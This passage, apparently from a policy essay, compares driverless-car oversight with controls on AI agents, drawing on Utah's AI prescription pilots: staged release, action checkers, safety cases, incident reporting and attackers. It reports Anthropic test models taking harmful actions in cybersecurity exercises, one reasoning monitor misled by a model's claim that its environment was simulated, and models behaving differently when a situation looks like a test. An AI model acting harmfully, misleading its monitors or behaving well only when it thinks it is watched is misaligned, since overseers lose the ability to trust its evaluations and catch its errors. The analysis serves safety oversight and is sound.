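One option is to limit the agent's actions instead of its tasks. An office agent might be allowed to read any company file and draft any document, but to pay only existing suppliers and email only colleagues. Those limits apply whether it is planning a party or closing the books. They become harder to write as the agent gets access to more systems. An agent connected to ten accounts has 90 ways to move information from one account to another, and some of those would reveal something private.

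Another reply is that a car's domain was never a list of everything that could happen. Koopman points out that gaps can lie even between familiar conditions. A car trained on dry and wet roads may handle damp ones badly. Similarly, one of Nolla's patients could have a rash that only looks like acne.

A system therefore has to recognize cases it can't handle and pass them to a person. In a separate pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, Utah requires the AI to send a case to a physician if it is complex, involves conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a system may not pass on the cases that most need a person.

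These replies show that a general agent can have a useful domain, but the domain's limits will also block some useful actions. For example, an agent that can pay only existing suppliers can't hire a new plumber when a pipe bursts. Customers who want an agent that can do anything will have to accept some actions that nobody has tested.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Waymo opens each new city gradually. Nolla's release is gradual too, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

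| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with physicians, and no serious adverse events.

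An AI could easily meet these targets by luck. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, we can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3%. With 500 patients, it is probably below 0.6%. An AI that physicians agree with only 91% of the time would have about a 10% chance of scoring 95 or better on 100 prescriptions. These targets may be good enough for acne, which Nolla chose partly because treating it is low-risk, but not for heart drugs.

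In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without a prior check, about one in 11 recommended renewals would have gone out against a physician's judgment. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

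Doctronic's AI can renew 192 drugs, and its early stages are larger than Nolla's. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases immediately and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But those 1,250 patients average fewer than seven per drug, so a good overall record could hide a problem with one drug, just as Waymo's good average hid its trouble with closed lanes.

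Sampling in the last stage is even worse at finding rare mistakes. If physicians review a random tenth of Nolla's prescriptions, about 29 patients would have to receive the same bad prescription before the reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A side effect would trigger a review sooner, but a treatment that didn't work might not.

Agents also differ from cars in how quickly they can reach more users. Waymo has to buy cars and set up depots before it can carry more people, so it has time to notice problems as it grows. An AI that has finished a trial with 500 patients could have 50,000 a month later. Regulators could make up for this by capping the number of users at each stage, including the last.

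### A second system that checks each action

Waymo's cars have a separate safety layer that blocks any proposed path that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it can make mistakes. It didn't keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes in November.

Like a driverless car, an agent can have its actions checked before they take effect, in this case by a program between the model and its tools. When the agent tries to pay a bill, the program could check that the supplier is on an approved list, the amount matches an order, and the bill hasn't already been paid. If any check failed, the program would hold the payment and ask a person. Checking payments is easier than checking a car's driving because most payments can wait an hour.

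How much the checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes one bad payment in 1,000, and the checker misses one bad payment in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad payment gets through in every 20,000 payments, which matches the earlier standard for transferring savings. But if a tenth of the agent's bad payments involve something that also fools the checker, such as a convincing forged invoice, one gets through about every 6,900 payments. Even if the checker caught all the others, one would still get through every 10,000 payments.

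When Anthropic tested its monitors on the cybersecurity incidents, one kind of monitor, which read the models' reasoning, missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor is more useful if it can check the facts independently, for example by looking up who owns a system before the agent changes it.

Agents' actions are also more varied than a car's. Engineers can describe any driving path by its positions and speeds, and the same physics applies to every path. No similar measure covers both a payment and an email. Harm can also build up over several actions that each look fine. An agent limited to $1,000 per payment could make ten payments of $900 to the same swindler, so the checker has to check the total as well as each payment.

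A checker can also be too strict. If it wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, it will interrupt about a quarter of 30-step tasks, and users may then start approving everything without reading it.

### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a driverless taxi might begin by claiming that the car can carry passengers in Austin. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the car obeys people directing traffic and that enough remote staff are on duty to handle a power cut. Each claim needs its own evidence. Waymo says it decides whether its cars are ready by combining several kinds of measurement with expert judgment.

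A safety case can reveal a weak assumption that a test score would hide. A key claim in a safety case for Anthropic's exercises would have been that the models couldn't reach the internet. This claim appeared in the models' instructions, but that wasn't evidence that it was true. A small program could have tried to connect to the internet before each exercise and canceled the exercise if the connection succeeded.

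An agreement rate of 95% with physicians would be evidence that Nolla's AI usually prescribes as they would, but not that it recognizes a dangerous condition that looks like acne. If one patient in 1,000 had such a condition, the first 100 patients would have less than a 10% chance of including a case, and the first 500 about a 40% chance. Nolla could get better evidence by showing the AI pictures of known cases, which is far cheaper than staging rare events with cars.

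Test evidence may be less reliable for agents than for cars because an AI model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test. Anthropic recreated one of the incidents as a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions less often than the original model had, but still did so about 30% of the time. Before taking these actions, they always correctly described the environment as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict what they would do in a real environment.

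### Reporting incidents

Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States must report many of their crashes to NHTSA. They have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they meet certain conditions, such as more than $1,000 in damage. Companies must report a crash however they learn of it, even from a news story they haven't verified.

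NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that this system takes all the companies together only 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees. A similar rule for agents could cover large financial losses, leaks of private data, permanently deleted records, and unauthorized access to systems.

The crash-reporting rule for cars doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges. That is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. A rule for agents could avoid this weakness by requiring companies to report how much their agents do, as well as how often they fail. Suppose one company's agents make 40 bad payments out of 20 million, and another's make ten out of one million. The first company's error rate is one-fifth of the second's, but without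 the totals its agents would look four times as bad.

NHTSA may address the problem for cars. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on how to assess driverless cars, and the rule is expected to include measures for tracking their safety.

The car rule also covers only crashes, not near misses. NHTSA considered adding near misses in 2026 but declined because of the extra paperwork. The rule therefore didn't require Waymo to report the times its cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. Koopman argues that an event that could have caused serious harm is a safety problem even if it caused none. Near misses should be easier to report for agents, because a checking program can automatically record every dangerous action it blocks.

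But agents' mistakes can be harder to notice than crashes. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed the ones that included this incident. NHTSA's five-day deadline starts when a company learns of a crash. A similar rule for agents would have let this incident go unreported for seven months, so it would also have to require companies to keep and search records.

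Some AI companies won't have records of what their agents did, because an agent may run on a customer's own computers or the customer may not let the developer see its work. NHTSA has the same problem with driver-assistance systems, because a carmaker may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. When an AI developer lacks the records, the duty to report might have to fall on the business using the agent.

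### Withdrawing permission

California could bar Waymo from freeways and leave its city taxis running because the state controls permission to drive without a human, and because a freeway is easy to tell from a city street.

Utah has similar power over its medical pilots. Its AI office can approve a pilot only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state can also change or cancel a pilot that misses its safety targets. If it canceled Nolla's pilot, Doctronic's could continue.

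The state has already had to decide whether to use this power. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately because they worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough oversight. Officials refused because a physician was still checking every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't address the board members' worry about the later ones. The board can only advise, so the officials who approved the pilot also decide whether it continues.

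Utah's contract with Nolla also bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to stop early, whether or not the regulator notices a problem.

But Utah has this control only because writing a prescription without a license is illegal. A company needed the state's permission to start, so the state could attach conditions. Nobody needs a license to send emails, book hotels or edit a spreadsheet, so for most of what agents do, a government has no permission to withdraw. A government that wanted the same control would first have to decide which actions should require approval, and large money transfers are more plausible candidates than small household purchases.

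### Agents face people who want them to fail

All these practices rely partly on records of ordinary use, which can be a poor guide to what an attacker will do. A particular misleading message might reach an agent by accident once in a billion emails, but someone who discovers that it works can send it a thousand times in a morning.

An outside team tried to misuse Doctronic's AI and found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that strict limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs without authorization.

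The limit on controlled drugs is a better answer to the objection than the point about typical users, which doesn't cover attackers. A person who tricks the AI might get an extra supply of blood-pressure pills, which is a problem, but they have much less reason to try than if they could get opioids. A company that can't predict every trick can still limit what an attacker would gain from one, for example by capping its shopping agent's daily spending.

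Developers can also pay outsiders to try to fool the agent before each expansion of the staged release. They would have to continue this after the final stage, because attackers will keep looking for new tricks, whereas floods don't change in response to what a driverless taxi has learned.
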